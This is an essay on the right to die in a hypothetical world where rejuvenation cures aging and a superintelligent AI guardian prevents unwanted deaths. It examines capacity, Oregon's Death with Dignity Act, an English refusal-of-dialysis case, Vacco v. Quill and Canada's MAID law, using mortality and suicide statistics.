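# The right to die in a world where AI has made aging curable

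## What changes when aging can be cured

The right to die is a person's right to decide when to die and, in some versions, to have others help. Courts, doctors and legislatures have mostly debated it for patients whom cancer, paralysis or old age has already brought close to death. The applicant, by contrast, is a hypothetical woman of 240 who is healthy and of sound mind and has wanted to die for ten years. She asks the artificial intelligence that protects her to let her die.

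In this scenario, doctors can stop or reverse aging with rejuvenation, a treatment that people must repeat to keep its effect. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, watches over everyone. This AI, called the guardian here, prevents the crashes, infections and poisonings that would otherwise kill people who no longer age, so almost nobody dies unwillingly. It could also prevent almost all deaths of people who want to die.

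In *Should we want to die?*, the philosopher Iskra Fileva writes that most people believe they should accept mortality but not choose death. Today a person can do both by living out a natural lifespan and letting death come when it does. Fileva doubts that the natural lifespan should guide us this way, since humans could have evolved to live as long as bristlecone pines or as briefly as mice. Once aging is cured, the applicant loses this compromise, because death will not come by itself and she can accept mortality only by choosing to die.

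Fileva imagines people much like her, biologically thirty-five after three and a half centuries, who no longer wish to live but are unable to end their lives. She also reassures readers that nobody would have to live longer than they wished unless anti-aging treatment became obligatory. The guardian weakens that reassurance, because an AI that can prevent any death could make survival obligatory without forcing treatment on anyone.

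### Who expects a cure, and how firmly

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, described how good the future might be if AI development went well. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes the passage on aging. Amodei reasoned that humans are not at a theoretical limit, because some turtles already live 200 years. Once the human lifespan reached 150, medicine might attain "escape velocity", adding at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes, and most people now alive could live as long as they wanted. He added that there was "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible". The turtles are weak evidence, since the existence of a long-lived animal doesn't establish that humans can live that long.

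At Davos in January 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that the human lifespan could double in five to ten years if AI can compress a century of biology into that time, and if a century would have been enough to double it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. The conclusion follows from the two assumptions, but each is itself a large forecast.

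In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) mostly assumes the cure and asks when it would be worth launching the AI that delivers it. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom also considers the case in which aging stays unsolved and people gain only 20 years, which lowers the limit to about 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on the cure and is not evidence that the cure will work.

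IBTimes Australia's *Can AI Help Reverse Aging?*, an overview from September 2026, reports that no therapy has yet extended healthy human lifespan. The most striking recent result it covers concerns rentosertib, a lung drug that Insilico Medicine designed with AI. Patients who took it looked younger on six "aging clocks", which estimate a body's age from chemical changes in the blood, while patients on placebo changed little. The analysis covered 42 people, and a younger reading on these clocks does not show that a patient will live longer.

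The closest thing to rejuvenation in a living person is a treatment for the eye. In October 2026 the Boston company Life Biosciences (2026) reported on the first three glaucoma patients in its trial of ER-100. All three tolerated the treatment for 56 days, and two did better on a test of their visual field. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) explains the method, which is called partial reprogramming. A virus carries three genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain, and an antibiotic keeps the genes switched on only while the patient takes it. The genes make an old cell more like a young one, ideally without changing its type. The main fear is that some cells will revert too far and become cancerous, which is one reason to begin with the eye, where a failure is less likely to kill.

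A trial of three people without a comparison group cannot show that the treatment works, and this one does not measure aging. The company's chief scientist told Ledford that whole-body rejuvenation remains a hope for later. The only data so far on a pill meant to reach every cell come from mice, according to Griffin (2026), in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*, a physician's newsletter. The mice belonged to a strain that ages very fast, the study is small and unpublished, and the gain in median lifespan was not statistically significant. Griffin also reports an estimate from David Sinclair, the Harvard biologist behind both treatments, that science now adds about three months of life expectancy a year. That is a quarter of what escape velocity requires. The applicant's world, in which aging is curable, is therefore an assumption, and nobody can responsibly predict when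 it will arrive.

### How long people would live

Aging shows up in mortality tables as a rising yearly risk of death. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives provisional 2025 figures of 61.6 deaths per 100,000 people aged 15 to 24 and 12,787.5 per 100,000 aged 85 and over, about 200 times the rate. Rejuvenation would keep the risk constant as people got older.

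If the yearly risk of death stays constant at h, the chance of surviving t years is very nearly e^(−ht), and the average remaining life is 1/h. Similarly, the chance of rolling a six is 1 in 6, so it takes six throws on average to get one. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 gives an average of 1,000 more years. Half the population would be dead after about 690 years, and the average is higher because a minority would live much longer.

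Bostrom estimates that people would live about 1,400 years on average if their risk of death stayed at the level of healthy people in their early twenties. In rich countries, that risk is 0.05 to 0.08% a year, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400. He considers the estimate conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes, and a superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths too.

When the risk of death does not change with age, the average remaining life is the same at every age. The applicant at 240 can therefore expect to live as many more years as she could at 25.

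Suppose the guardian removes every cause of death except suicide. KFF, an American health-policy organization, puts the age-adjusted US suicide rate for 2024 at 13.7 per 100,000 in *Suicide Deaths*. The rate changes little from year to year. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) reports 14.2 for 2018 and 14.1 for 2023. At a constant 14 per 100,000 a year (h = 0.00014), about 3% of the population would have died by suicide after 240 years, and about 13% after 1,000 years. After 5,000 years, the surviving share would be e^(−0.7), or just under 50%. Suicide would account for nearly all deaths in the guardian's world, compared with roughly one in 63 American deaths in 2025 (48,789 of some 3.09 million).

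This calculation is an illustration and a poor forecast, because suicide rates change. Among Americans aged 75 and over in 2023, Garnett and Zehner give rates of 40.7 per 100,000 for men and 5.1 for women. If the men's rate held forever, half the population would die by suicide in about 1,700 years. At the women's rate, it would take about 13,600. Nobody knows which rate, if either, would apply to a person with an old memory and a young body. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same risk. If only one person in ten were at risk, suicide could never kill more than a tenth of the population. Bostrom also lists suicidal depression among the causes of death that a superintelligence could reduce.

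A guardian that quickly granted wishes to die would raise the figure instead. The US CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates that 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024 and 2.2 million attempted it. There were 48,824 suicides, so nearly 300 adults seriously considered it for each death. If the guardian treated every such thought as a request and granted it, chosen deaths would be hundreds of times the present suicide rate.

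### What the applicant could ask for

She might only want to refuse treatment, a right that most legal systems already grant to patients of sound mind. She would skip her next rejuvenation and begin to age. If she started with the body of a thirty-year-old, she would live roughly 40 more years, going by Bostrom's round figure for the present world. Illnesses would come toward the end, and because the guardian could cure each one, she would have to keep refusing.

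Suicide without help is quicker, and the person who wants to die finds the means and acts alone. In assisted suicide, someone else supplies the means, but the person still performs the final act. In euthanasia, a doctor performs the final act at the person's request. "Assisted dying" means either assisted suicide or euthanasia, and many laws permit one and forbid the other.

The guardian's duties to her depend on the kind of right she has. If she has a liberty to die, nobody may stop her, and if she has a claim, somebody must help her. A bare permission is weaker than a liberty, because she does no wrong by ending her life but others do no wrong by preventing it. Suicide has roughly this status in many countries today, where it is not a crime but the police may still force their way in to prevent it.

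If her right to die is a liberty, the guardian must not interfere. It may not rejuvenate her by force or stop her from ending her life on her own, even when it foresees her death. If the liberty extends to assisted dying, the guardian also may not stop a willing doctor from helping her. But a liberty obliges no one to help, so if every doctor refuses, she has no complaint against any of them. If her right is a claim, the guardian, or some institution it answers to, must find someone to help her or provide the help itself.

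Among human beings, the difference between a liberty and a claim is fairly clear, since a neighbor respects a liberty by doing nothing. But the applicant has no way to leave the guardian's protection, so the guardian must switch it off around her to respect her liberty, knowing what will follow. That could count as helping her die. It could also count as removing an obstacle that the guardian itself put there, which seems the better description if nobody ever asked her whether she wanted the protection. Even so, a liberty may be worth little to her if the guardian has removed everything dangerous from the world. She would then need a claim to get what a person today can get with a liberty. Which of these rights a guardian should recognize is a separate and harder question.

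### Capacity

Almost every proposal to honor a request like hers, whether as a liberty or as a claim, first requires that she have capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Capacity can vary by decision and over time. A confused patient may be able to choose who should look after her but not whether to have an operation, and she may regain an ability she lost during a fever once the fever passes. Doctors normally presume that an adult has capacity unless they have reason to doubt it.

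The assessment is mostly a conversation. The assessor explains the situation and the options, then asks the applicant to repeat them in her own words. She would have to say what rejuvenation does, what will happen if she continues it, and that death is permanent. She must also understand that these facts apply to her. An applicant who recited them well but expected to wake up again after dying would fail this part. The assessor then asks how she reached her decision and checks whether it follows from things she cares about, even if the assessor does not care about them. Finally, she has to state a choice and, for a grave decision, hold to it when asked again. A careful assessor also looks for conditions that can impair these abilities, such as delirium, intoxication or severe depression. A diagnosis alone does not show that she is unable to decide, because many people with a mental disorder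 can still weigh a decision.

If the wish to die counted as proof that capacity is missing, nobody who asked to die could pass the test. A more serious dispute is whether patients who stand to lose more should have to show stronger evidence of capacity. Some ethicists think they should, and many doctors behave this way in practice. The applicant stands to lose perhaps 1,400 years, far more than any patient now living. If the standard rose in proportion, it might be beyond any human mind, and the test would become a ban. It seems more sensible for the assessor to check more carefully when the stakes are higher, but to require the same abilities.

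The requirement that she understand the alternative is also hard to apply in her case, because neither she nor a human assessor can picture another thousand years. But people marry, emigrate and have children without being able to picture what follows, and nobody concludes that they lack capacity. The guardian could presumably predict her future better than any doctor and might detect a temporary illness that a doctor would miss. However, it would also choose what to tell her about that future, and so would influence the answers it was assessing.

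## Oregon: six months to live, and the person who refuses treatment

An Oregon doctor would probably find that the applicant has capacity and would then have to turn her away because she is healthy. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act lets doctors prescribe lethal medication only to people who are dying. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Frequently Asked Questions*, voters passed the Act by 51% to 49% in 1994. An injunction delayed it until October 1997, and a month later voters rejected a repeal by 60% to 40%. Oregon was the first US state to legalize assisted suicide, and several others have since copied its law.

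### What the Act requires

The statute, reproduced in the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon's Death with Dignity Act*, requires a patient to be at least 18 and "capable", meaning able to make and communicate health care decisions. She must also have a terminal disease, which the Act defines as "an incurable and irreversible disease" that doctors reasonably expect to kill her within six months.

She first makes her request to the doctor mainly responsible for treating the disease. That doctor decides whether she meets the conditions and explains her diagnosis and prognosis, the risks and likely result of taking the medication, and the alternatives, including hospice care and pain control. A second doctor then examines her and her records and must confirm in writing that the disease is terminal and that she is capable, informed and acting voluntarily. If either doctor suspects that depression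 or another mental disorder is impairing her judgment, she must see a psychiatrist or psychologist, and nobody may write the prescription until that specialist has ruled this out.

The patient has to ask twice aloud, normally at least 15 days apart, and once in writing before two witnesses. At least one witness must not be a relative, an heir or an employee of the institution treating her. She can withdraw her request at any time, whatever her mental state. Once she has the medication, she decides whether and when to take it, and she must take it herself. The Act therefore permits assisted suicide and forbids euthanasia, although a death under its terms does not legally count as suicide or assisted suicide.

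Oregon gives a dying patient the liberty to seek help in dying and a willing doctor the liberty to provide it, but the patient has no claim to anyone's help, so no doctor has to take part.

The applicant is an informed adult with capacity who has wanted to die for ten years, longer than the 15 days Oregon normally requires. She meets every condition except having a terminal disease. Under the Act, nobody qualifies "solely because of age or disability", so she could not argue that being 240 years old is enough.

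For terminally ill patients, the six-month limit caps how much life they can lose through a mistaken decision. It also means that they choose only how and when to die, because their disease will soon kill them anyway. The applicant could lose some 1,400 years through a mistake, and it is not already certain that she will die at all. A defender of the Act could reasonably say that it is right to exclude her.

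### Who uses the law, and why

The Oregon Health Authority's *2025 Oregon Death with Dignity Act Data Summary* (2026) reports that 637 people received prescriptions for lethal medication in 2025, up from 609 the year before. By late January 2026, the agency knew of 400 people who had died from the medication during 2025, about 1% of all deaths in Oregon. Their median age was 76, 61% had cancer, and 92% were in hospice care. Doctors had referred only two for a psychiatric evaluation. Twenty-four had lived longer than the six months their doctors predicted, so a six-month prognosis is inexact even for people who are plainly dying.

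Many people who receive the medication never take it. Of the 637, 358 took it and died, and 100 died of other causes without taking it. The agency did not yet know what had happened with the remaining 179. Eighty had died, but nobody had reported whether they took the medication, and the other 99 may still have been alive. Since 1997, 5,520 people have received prescriptions, and 3,691 (67%) have died from the medication. Some of the others presumably wanted the reassurance that they could end their lives if things became unbearable. Others may have died too soon or become too ill to take it, and the totals do not separate these groups.

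Doctors report the following concerns among patients who died from the medication. A patient can have several.

| Concern | 2025 | 1998–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing autonomy | 89% | 90% |
| Less able to do what makes life enjoyable | 89% | 90% |
| Loss of dignity | 65% | 70% |
| Losing control of bodily functions | 53% | 44% |
| Being a burden on family, friends or caregivers | 40% | 47% |
| Inadequate pain control, or concern about it | 37% | 29% |
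| Financial implications of treatment | 6% | 6% |

These answers are second-hand, because a doctor or other health professional fills in the questionnaire after the patient's death, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Public Health's Role*. The pain figure also includes patients who were only worried about pain, so fewer than 37% may have been in pain.

Opponents of assisted suicide cite the order of the list. Americans United for Life's *Disturbing Data* (2026) argues that these patients mostly fear disability, and that disabled people live with the same losses and need support. This is a fair objection to anyone who defends the law as a remedy for pain. But nearly all of these patients were in hospice care with a fatal disease, and many had probably already begun to experience the losses. The questionnaire does not show how many would have wanted to live with the same disability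 if they had not been dying.

Rejuvenation and a guardian that could cure illness would together end most of the pain and the loss of bodily control. Few people would need nursing, so few would fear being a burden. Worries about money could last longer, since someone has to pay each time a person repeats the treatment.

Rejuvenation only partly addresses the two most common concerns, loss of autonomy and loss of enjoyment. A young body restores autonomy in the sense of washing, dressing and walking without help. But autonomy can also mean deciding how one's life goes, including how it ends, and the applicant has less of that than a dying patient in Oregon because the guardian can keep her alive against her will. Thirty of the patients who died in 2025 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually paralyzes the muscles and had probably left them unable to do many things they enjoyed.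 The applicant can still do everything she used to enjoy, so if she no longer enjoys any of it, rejuvenation can't help her further.

The Oregon figures suggest that most requests would disappear along with the illnesses behind them. They provide little information about the few that would remain, because people like the applicant don't qualify under the Act and so aren't in the data.

### A woman who did not want to grow old

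The applicant can stop rejuvenation under the right to refuse treatment, without a prescription. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (MacDonald, 2015), an English judge in the Court of Protection had to decide how far that right extends for a patient who was likely to recover and dreaded getting old. The court rules on the affairs of adults who may lack capacity.

The patient, known as C, was about 50. She had been married four times, and her priorities were her looks, men, money and what she called a life that "sparkles". Within a year she had been treated for breast cancer, separated from a long-term partner, and lost her business and her home. In September 2015 she tried to kill herself. She survived with liver and kidney damage and needed dialysis for four hours three times a week.

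One of her doctors put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95%, but thought it would fall below 20% if they had not recovered within three months. By the hearing she was in her tenth week. Without dialysis she would probably die in five to ten days, but she refused to continue it. The hospital asked the court to declare that she lacked capacity and to authorize treatment under restraint, which would have meant sedating her almost to unconsciousness for every session.

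The Mental Capacity Act 2005 adds to the usual test of capacity that the person must be able to retain the relevant information, and it counts an inability only if an impairment of the mind or brain causes it. An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. The hospital accepted that C could understand and retain the information and communicate a decision, but denied that she could use or weigh the information. Two psychiatrists agreed. They thought that C rigidly denied she would recover and could not imagine a future in which she had. Both attributed this, with some hesitation, to a personality disorder. A third found that she had capacity, but he explained his reasoning so poorly that the judge used his report mainly as a record of what C had said.

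MacDonald decided, on balance, that C had capacity. C's medical records showed that the news she received had not been consistently good. On 2 November, for instance, a doctor told her that no one could predict how long her recovery would take or how complete it would be, so her pessimism the next day was not irrational. She had also told the third psychiatrist, "I know that I could get better," and added that she didn't want it.

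The central distinction in the judgment is between a person who cannot weigh a fact and one who weighs it but gives it no weight. Only the first fails the test for capacity. MacDonald thought one of the psychiatrists had set the standard too high by expecting C to reach a balanced and nuanced position, which many people with capacity never do.

C's fear of age recurs in the evidence. She had said of growing old that she "just would not let it happen", and she was angry to learn that she would be a grandmother. Her daughter told the court that C equated being old with being ugly, and would have refused the life available to her even with working kidneys. But she was also exhausted by the treatment, afraid of lifelong dialysis, unwilling to be poor, and still determined to die. MacDonald acknowledged that her reasons might horrify many people but held that this was not evidence of incapacity.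 He called the case finely balanced and noted that her doctors could keep trying to persuade her. The case summary *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and Another* (2022) records that C had died by April 2016, when the court returned to the question of her anonymity.

Rejuvenation could have restored C's looks but not her money, and nobody can know whether she would then have accepted dialysis. The judgment makes it less of a problem for the applicant that no one can picture another thousand years, because MacDonald held that a person needs to weigh only the salient facts, not every detail of each option. The applicant can understand that she would stay healthy and might be happy again, and still give those facts no weight. A court that followed MacDonald would probably let her stop rejuvenation even if her only reason was that she wanted to die.

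### Letting die and helping to die

C's doctors had to let her refuse dialysis, but any doctor who gave her something to end her life would have committed a crime. The best-known defense of that distinction is the US Supreme Court's *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). Three New York doctors and three gravely ill patients challenged the state's ban on assisting suicide. They argued that New York failed to treat like cases alike, because it allowed dying patients on life support to have it removed but denied a quick death to equally ill patients who were not on it. A federal appeals court agreed, and wrote that ending a life by withdrawing life support was "nothing more nor less than assisted suicide".

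The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Chief Justice William Rehnquist gave two grounds, causation and intent. He reasoned that a patient who refuses treatment dies of the underlying disease, while a patient who takes lethal medication dies of the medication. He also argued that a doctor who withdraws treatment may intend only to respect the patient's wishes and stop doing something useless, and that the patient may not intend to die. But a doctor who assists a suicide "must, necessarily and indubitably, intend primarily that the patient be made dead", Rehnquist wrote, quoting Leon Kass's congressional testimony.

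New York's ban on assisted suicide was constitutional if it had a rational link to a legitimate purpose, which is an easy test to meet. The Court conceded that the line between assisted suicide and refusing treatment might not always be clear. It allowed states to draw that line but did not require them to, and Oregon's Act took effect four months later.

The argument from causation is weaker than it looks. If a greedy nephew turns off his uncle's ventilator, nobody says he merely let the disease kill his uncle. When a doctor turns off the same ventilator, we call it letting die because the patient asked for it. But a patient who asks for lethal medication has also consented, so consent cannot be what separates the two cases. In C's case, the underlying disease itself resulted from a suicide attempt. The Oregon Health Authority does not follow the Court's account of causation either. It advises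 doctors to record the terminal disease as the cause of death and to mark the death "natural", though it does so to protect confidentiality, not because of a theory of causation.

The argument from intent has exceptions on both sides. C refused dialysis partly to die, and her daughter reported that C would have tried to kill herself again if she had recovered. An Oregon doctor who writes a prescription knows that many patients never use it. He may intend only for the patient to have the choice, and be glad if she dies peacefully without it. Kass's claim that the doctor "necessarily" intends the patient's death is therefore too strong.

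A better defense of the line is that forcing treatment on C would have meant sedating her and putting her on a machine again and again, while denying her a lethal prescription would not have required anyone to touch her. This difference explains why even people who think C made a terrible choice may object to forcing dialysis on her. The same defense would protect the applicant from forced rejuvenation. But it concerns only what others may do to a patient, so it doesn't settle whether helping her to die is wrong. The Court's other grounds for the ban, including preventing suicide and protecting vulnerable people from pressure, would need separate evidence.

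### When refusal makes a disease terminal

The Oregon Act does not specify whether a disease is terminal if the patient would live with treatment but exercises the right to refuse it. Fabian Stahle, a Swede who opposes euthanasia, emailed this question to the Oregon Health Authority in December 2017, as Schadenberg (2018) recounts in *The Oregon Assisted Suicide Act is designed to deceive*. Stahle had read a Swedish report in which Linda Ganzini, a professor from Oregon, said that the six months refer to life expectancy without treatment to slow the disease.

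Schadenberg (2018), who runs the Euthanasia Prevention Coalition, reproduces the replies. Craig New, an analyst at the agency, confirmed Ganzini's reading. He wrote that the question was whether the patient would probably die within six months if the disease took its course "absent further treatment". Stahle then asked about a patient who turns down a treatment that might prolong her life or cure her, and about a diabetic who stops taking the medication that keeps him alive. New answered that the law did not specifically address these cases but that both patients would qualify. The Washington Times (2018) also quotes him as saying that if a patient could not pay for a cure, one could argue that the disease "remains incurable".

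The agency has never adopted this as its official interpretation. Its spokesman told the newspaper that the Act did not specify whether a patient must first exhaust all treatment. Schadenberg (2018) noticed that in spring 2018 the agency added a statement to its website repeating this point and adding that it does not interpret the statute beyond its reporting rules. The statement is still there. Tom Jeanne, Oregon's deputy state health officer, told the Irish parliament much the same in his *Opening Statement* (2023), saying that patients and their physicians decide about treatment. In practice, two doctors settle the question for each patient.

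It is unclear how often patients qualify this way. The agency's spokesman said in 2018 that it had no record of anyone with a non-terminal chronic illness using the law. David Grube, the medical director of Compassion & Choices, which campaigns for assisted dying, said he had turned down a diabetic patient and offered a referral to another doctor. William Toffler, a physician who opposes assisted dying, replied that no one could check. He has a point, because the agency does not investigate whether patients met the criteria, and it destroys its source documents about a year after each annual report. The 2025 figures include 12 deaths under "endocrine/metabolic disease", the category that covers diabetes, with no indication of whether any of those patients had refused treatment.

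New's reading fits some diseases better than others. Diabetes is treatable but usually incurable, and it can kill without insulin, so a diabetic who stops treatment might meet the definition. A disease is much harder to call incurable when the patient has turned down a cure. Oregon's *SB 1003*, a 2025 bill, would have removed this difficulty by replacing "an incurable and irreversible disease" with "a terminal illness". The statute on the agency's website still has the older wording.

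In the applicant's world, eligibility depends largely on how those words are read. Suppose she stops rejuvenation and eventually develops cancer or heart failure, which the guardian could cure. On a strict reading, her disease is curable and she never qualifies. Nobody else would qualify either, so the Act would remain in force with no eligible patients. On New's reading, she qualifies once she has declined the cure and has six months left, so anyone willing to refuse treatment and wait could become eligible.

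Even under that reading, she would wait some 40 years to be spared six months at most, and in the meantime she would go through the loss of strength and independence that Oregon's patients ask to escape. She could qualify sooner only if she caught something deadly and refused treatment for it, so a rule meant to limit assisted suicide to people who are already dying would give her a reason to make herself ill.

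### Whether stopping rejuvenation is suicide

If refusing rejuvenation is suicide, as the philosopher John K. Davis believes, then many people who would never think of themselves as suicidal would be committing it. His book *New Methuselahs* (2018) discusses the "Will-nots", people who could have life extension but don't want it. According to the Wellcome Collection's catalogue, he asks whether refusing or discontinuing it is suicide and, if so, whether that makes it immoral. In an abstract reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Recent Bioethical Ruminations on Longevity, Ranging From Sane to Offensive via Self-Parody*, he answers that refusal is a form of suicide, so the Will-nots must choose between a longer life they don't want and a suicide they may, "probably mistakenly", consider immoral.

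The comparison with insulin supports him. Most people would say that a diabetic who stops taking insulin in order to die has killed himself, even though diabetes causes the death. Rejuvenation is also a repeated treatment that holds off a predictable death. If stopping insulin can be suicide, stopping rejuvenation probably can be too.

But the diabetic in this example wants to die, and many Will-nots may not. People often do things they expect to shorten their lives, such as smoking, climbing mountains or declining a third round of chemotherapy, and we don't usually call that suicide. A simple test of what someone intends is how she would feel if she didn't die as expected. A man who gives up rejuvenation because he hates the treatment would be delighted if he stopped aging anyway. The applicant would be dismayed, because her plan would have failed. By this test her refusal is suicide and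 his is not. C's refusal was suicide too, since she intended to die whether or not her kidneys recovered.

A woman who wants to grow old and die at about 85, as her grandparents did, is harder to classify. She would be disappointed if she never aged, so in a sense she intends to die. Yet there may be no day in the next fifty years on which she would want to die. Ottsjo (2024), presenting an interview with Davis, compares turning down life extension to choosing lifelong celibacy. The comparison suits her, because she is giving up something most people want for the sake of a certain kind of life. "Suicide" also seems a poor word for her decision because, on almost any day before her death, she could go back to rejuvenation and reverse the aging that had already taken place.

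Society's needs complicate the definition further. Nicholas Agar, reviewing Davis's book *New Methuselahs* under the same title, writes that Davis notes but downplays the bad effects that longer lives might have on society. If those effects were serious, some people might give up rejuvenation to make room for others. A definition that required only foreseeing one's own death would put these people in the same category as the applicant, though most of us would call their choice a sacrifice.

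The choice of definition would matter a great deal if the guardian had orders to prevent suicide. Under Davis's definition, it would have to rejuvenate everyone, including the woman who wants to grow old. A definition based on intent would spare her, but the guardian would have to investigate the motives behind every missed treatment, and the applicant could get through the investigation by claiming to dislike the treatment. MacDonald's approach needs neither definition, because C's right to refuse dialysis did not depend on whether she was trying to die.

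## Canada: suffering that no acceptable treatment can relieve

In England, C could refuse dialysis but had no right to a doctor's help in dying. In Canada, a seriously ill patient may refuse a treatment that would relieve her suffering, and then ask a doctor to end her life because the suffering continues. Canadians call this help medical assistance in dying (MAID), a term that covers both euthanasia and assisted suicide.

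### From Carter to Bill C-7

In *Carter v. Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the criminal ban on assisted dying for competent adults who clearly consented and had "a grievous and irremediable medical condition" that caused them enduring, intolerable suffering. The Court held, in a passage quoted by a Senate of Canada committee, that the ban violated these adults' constitutional right to life, liberty and security of the person. The condition could be an illness, a disease or a disability, and the patient did not have to be dying.

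Parliament's 2016 law was narrower. It protected doctors and nurse practitioners from prosecution only if the patient's natural death had become "reasonably foreseeable". In *Truchon* (2019), the Superior Court of Quebec held that this condition violated the same right and the right to equality. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Bill C-7* (2022), the equality violation failed the Oakes test, which Canadian courts use to decide whether a government can justify limiting a right. The ruling applied only in Quebec, but the federal government did not appeal, and in 2021 Parliament changed the law nationwide with Bill C-7.

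Department of Justice Canada's *Legislative Background* sets out the test that resulted. The patient must be an adult with capacity who asks voluntarily and gives informed consent. She must also have a grievous and irremediable condition, which means that she

- has a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability (a mental illness alone does not count at present),
- is in an advanced state of irreversible decline in capability, and
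- endures physical or psychological suffering that is intolerable to her and "cannot be relieved under conditions that they consider acceptable".

Many cases depend on the last clause. A man's nerve pain might respond to a drug that leaves him drowsy all day. If he would rather have the pain than the drowsiness, his suffering counts as irremediable, whether or not a reasonable patient would take the drug. Another man with the same damage who didn't mind being drowsy would not qualify. Whether suffering is irremediable therefore depends partly on what the patient is willing to put up with. There is a good reason for this, since otherwise patients would have to accept treatments they hate to prove that they are suffering.

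### Two tracks

Bill C-7 kept the foreseeability of death as a way of sorting patients. Those whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable go through Track 1, and everyone else goes through Track 2. Track 1 has no fixed limit like Oregon's six months, but the patient must be approaching the end of her life in the near term. An illness that will kill her in several years would not normally be enough.

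| | Track 1: death foreseeable | Track 2: death not foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Two independent practitioners | The same, with input from someone who has expertise in the condition |
| Minimum time | None | 90 days, unless she is about to lose capacity |
| Information | Ways to relieve her suffering, including palliative care | Also counselling, disability support and community services, with an offer of a consultation |
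| Alternatives | No extra requirement | She and the practitioners must agree that she has seriously considered reasonable ways to relieve her suffering |
| Consent on the day | She can waive it in advance if she risks losing capacity | Required |

The Department of Justice Canada justifies the extra safeguards by pointing out that a mistake could end the life of a patient who was not dying and who might have become used to her condition or found a treatment that helped. The option to waive consent on the day of the procedure responds to the case of Audrey Parker, who had terminal cancer and had been approved for MAID. She chose to die earlier than she wanted because she was afraid of losing the capacity to consent before her preferred date.

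In 2024, MAID accounted for 16,499 deaths, or 5.1% of all deaths in Canada, bringing the total since 2016 to 76,475. These figures appear in *Liberals cut off debate on Bill C-41*, an article by Rebel News, a conservative outlet hostile to the law's expansion. They were still in use in November 2026. *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada* (Ireland, 2026) noted in June that Health Canada's latest data ended with 2024.

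Canada had 5,631 assisted deaths in 2019, before Bill C-7, or 2.0% of all deaths. The new law accounts for little of the increase since then, because death was reasonably foreseeable in 95.6% of the 2024 cases. The rest, a little over 700 people, died through Track 2. Canada's share is about five times Oregon's. This may be partly because Canadian doctors can administer the lethal drugs themselves and don't have to predict death within six months.

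In the guardian's world, a person's natural death would be foreseeable only if she had refused treatment, so nearly everyone who asked for an assisted death would fall under the rules that only a few hundred Canadians use now.

### Housing, money and care

Disability-rights advocates say some people ask for MAID because they lack housing, money or care. The acceptable-treatment clause makes this possible. Suppose a paralyzed woman finds life in an institution intolerable but would be content at home with paid help. If nobody will pay for the help, her suffering can't be relieved on terms she accepts, for a reason unrelated to her body. An Oregon official reasoned similarly when he suggested that a disease "remains incurable" if the patient can't afford the cure. Bill C-7 requires practitioners to tell the woman about available services but doesn't require anyone to provide them.

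When the government proposed the bill, Canada's Department of Justice conceded that loneliness, isolation, hopelessness and inadequate support were among the things that could lead someone who is not dying to ask for MAID. It also mentioned two lawsuits, Foley in Ontario and Katzenback in Saskatchewan, which alleged that the law failed to protect people who were offered MAID in place of adequate support.

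At hearings of the House of Commons justice committee in November 2026, Trudo Lemmens, a law professor who had sat on Ontario's MAID death review committee, cited a coroner's document about an autistic person. The document treated the person's unemployment and loneliness as contributing to eligibility for MAID, according to Rebel News' *MP asks Quebec MAID doctor if advance-request deaths amount to "murder"*.

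Ramona Coelho, a family doctor from the same review committee, described a man in his thirties whom others had judged unable to make his own treatment decisions. He was at first ineligible for MAID but became eligible after hospital meetings, though his health had not changed. Rebel News' *Family asked staff not to tell man he could change his mind* reports that, by her account, the nurses' notes record a relative making that request. The justice committee ordered the chief coroner to hand over the records, but for now this is one doctor's allegation, and it concerns family pressure more than poverty.

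These cases are disturbing, but they can't show how often poverty contributes to a request for assisted death. An allegation in a lawsuit is not a finding, and Lemmens and Coelho described cases that had worried them. Measuring this would require asking each patient whether she would still want to die if she had a suitable home, enough money and good care, and then checking whether her answer was realistic.

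Defenders of the law reply that poverty alone qualifies nobody, because two practitioners must still find a serious illness and an advanced decline. This is true, but it doesn't address the critics' point that poverty leads these people, who are eligible because of illness, to ask for MAID. In April 2026 MPs debated Bill C-260, which would stop government employees from raising MAID with people who had not asked about it. Supporters wanted to protect vulnerable people and veterans. Opponents, including the Liberals, said the bill lacked evidence and that existing safeguards and training were enough, according to openparliament.ca's summary of the debate.

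A stronger reply is that refusing the paralyzed woman's request would not get her a home. She would stay in the institution against her will, and the government would be no more likely to pay for help. Critics can answer that if death is easy to obtain, governments will be under less pressure to pay for the alternatives. Both claims could be true, and then a rule that was kinder to her would be worse for disabled people who come after her.

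The guardian could prevent this dilemma by giving everyone a home, an income and any care they needed. Requests to die that arose from lacking these would presumably stop. The applicant has had all three and still wants to die, so the simplest form of the objection does not apply to her.

Some of these problems would remain. The autistic person in Ontario was unemployed and lonely, and an income would not make other people need their work or enjoy their company. Relatives could still pressure someone to die, although the guardian would be more likely than a busy nurse to notice.

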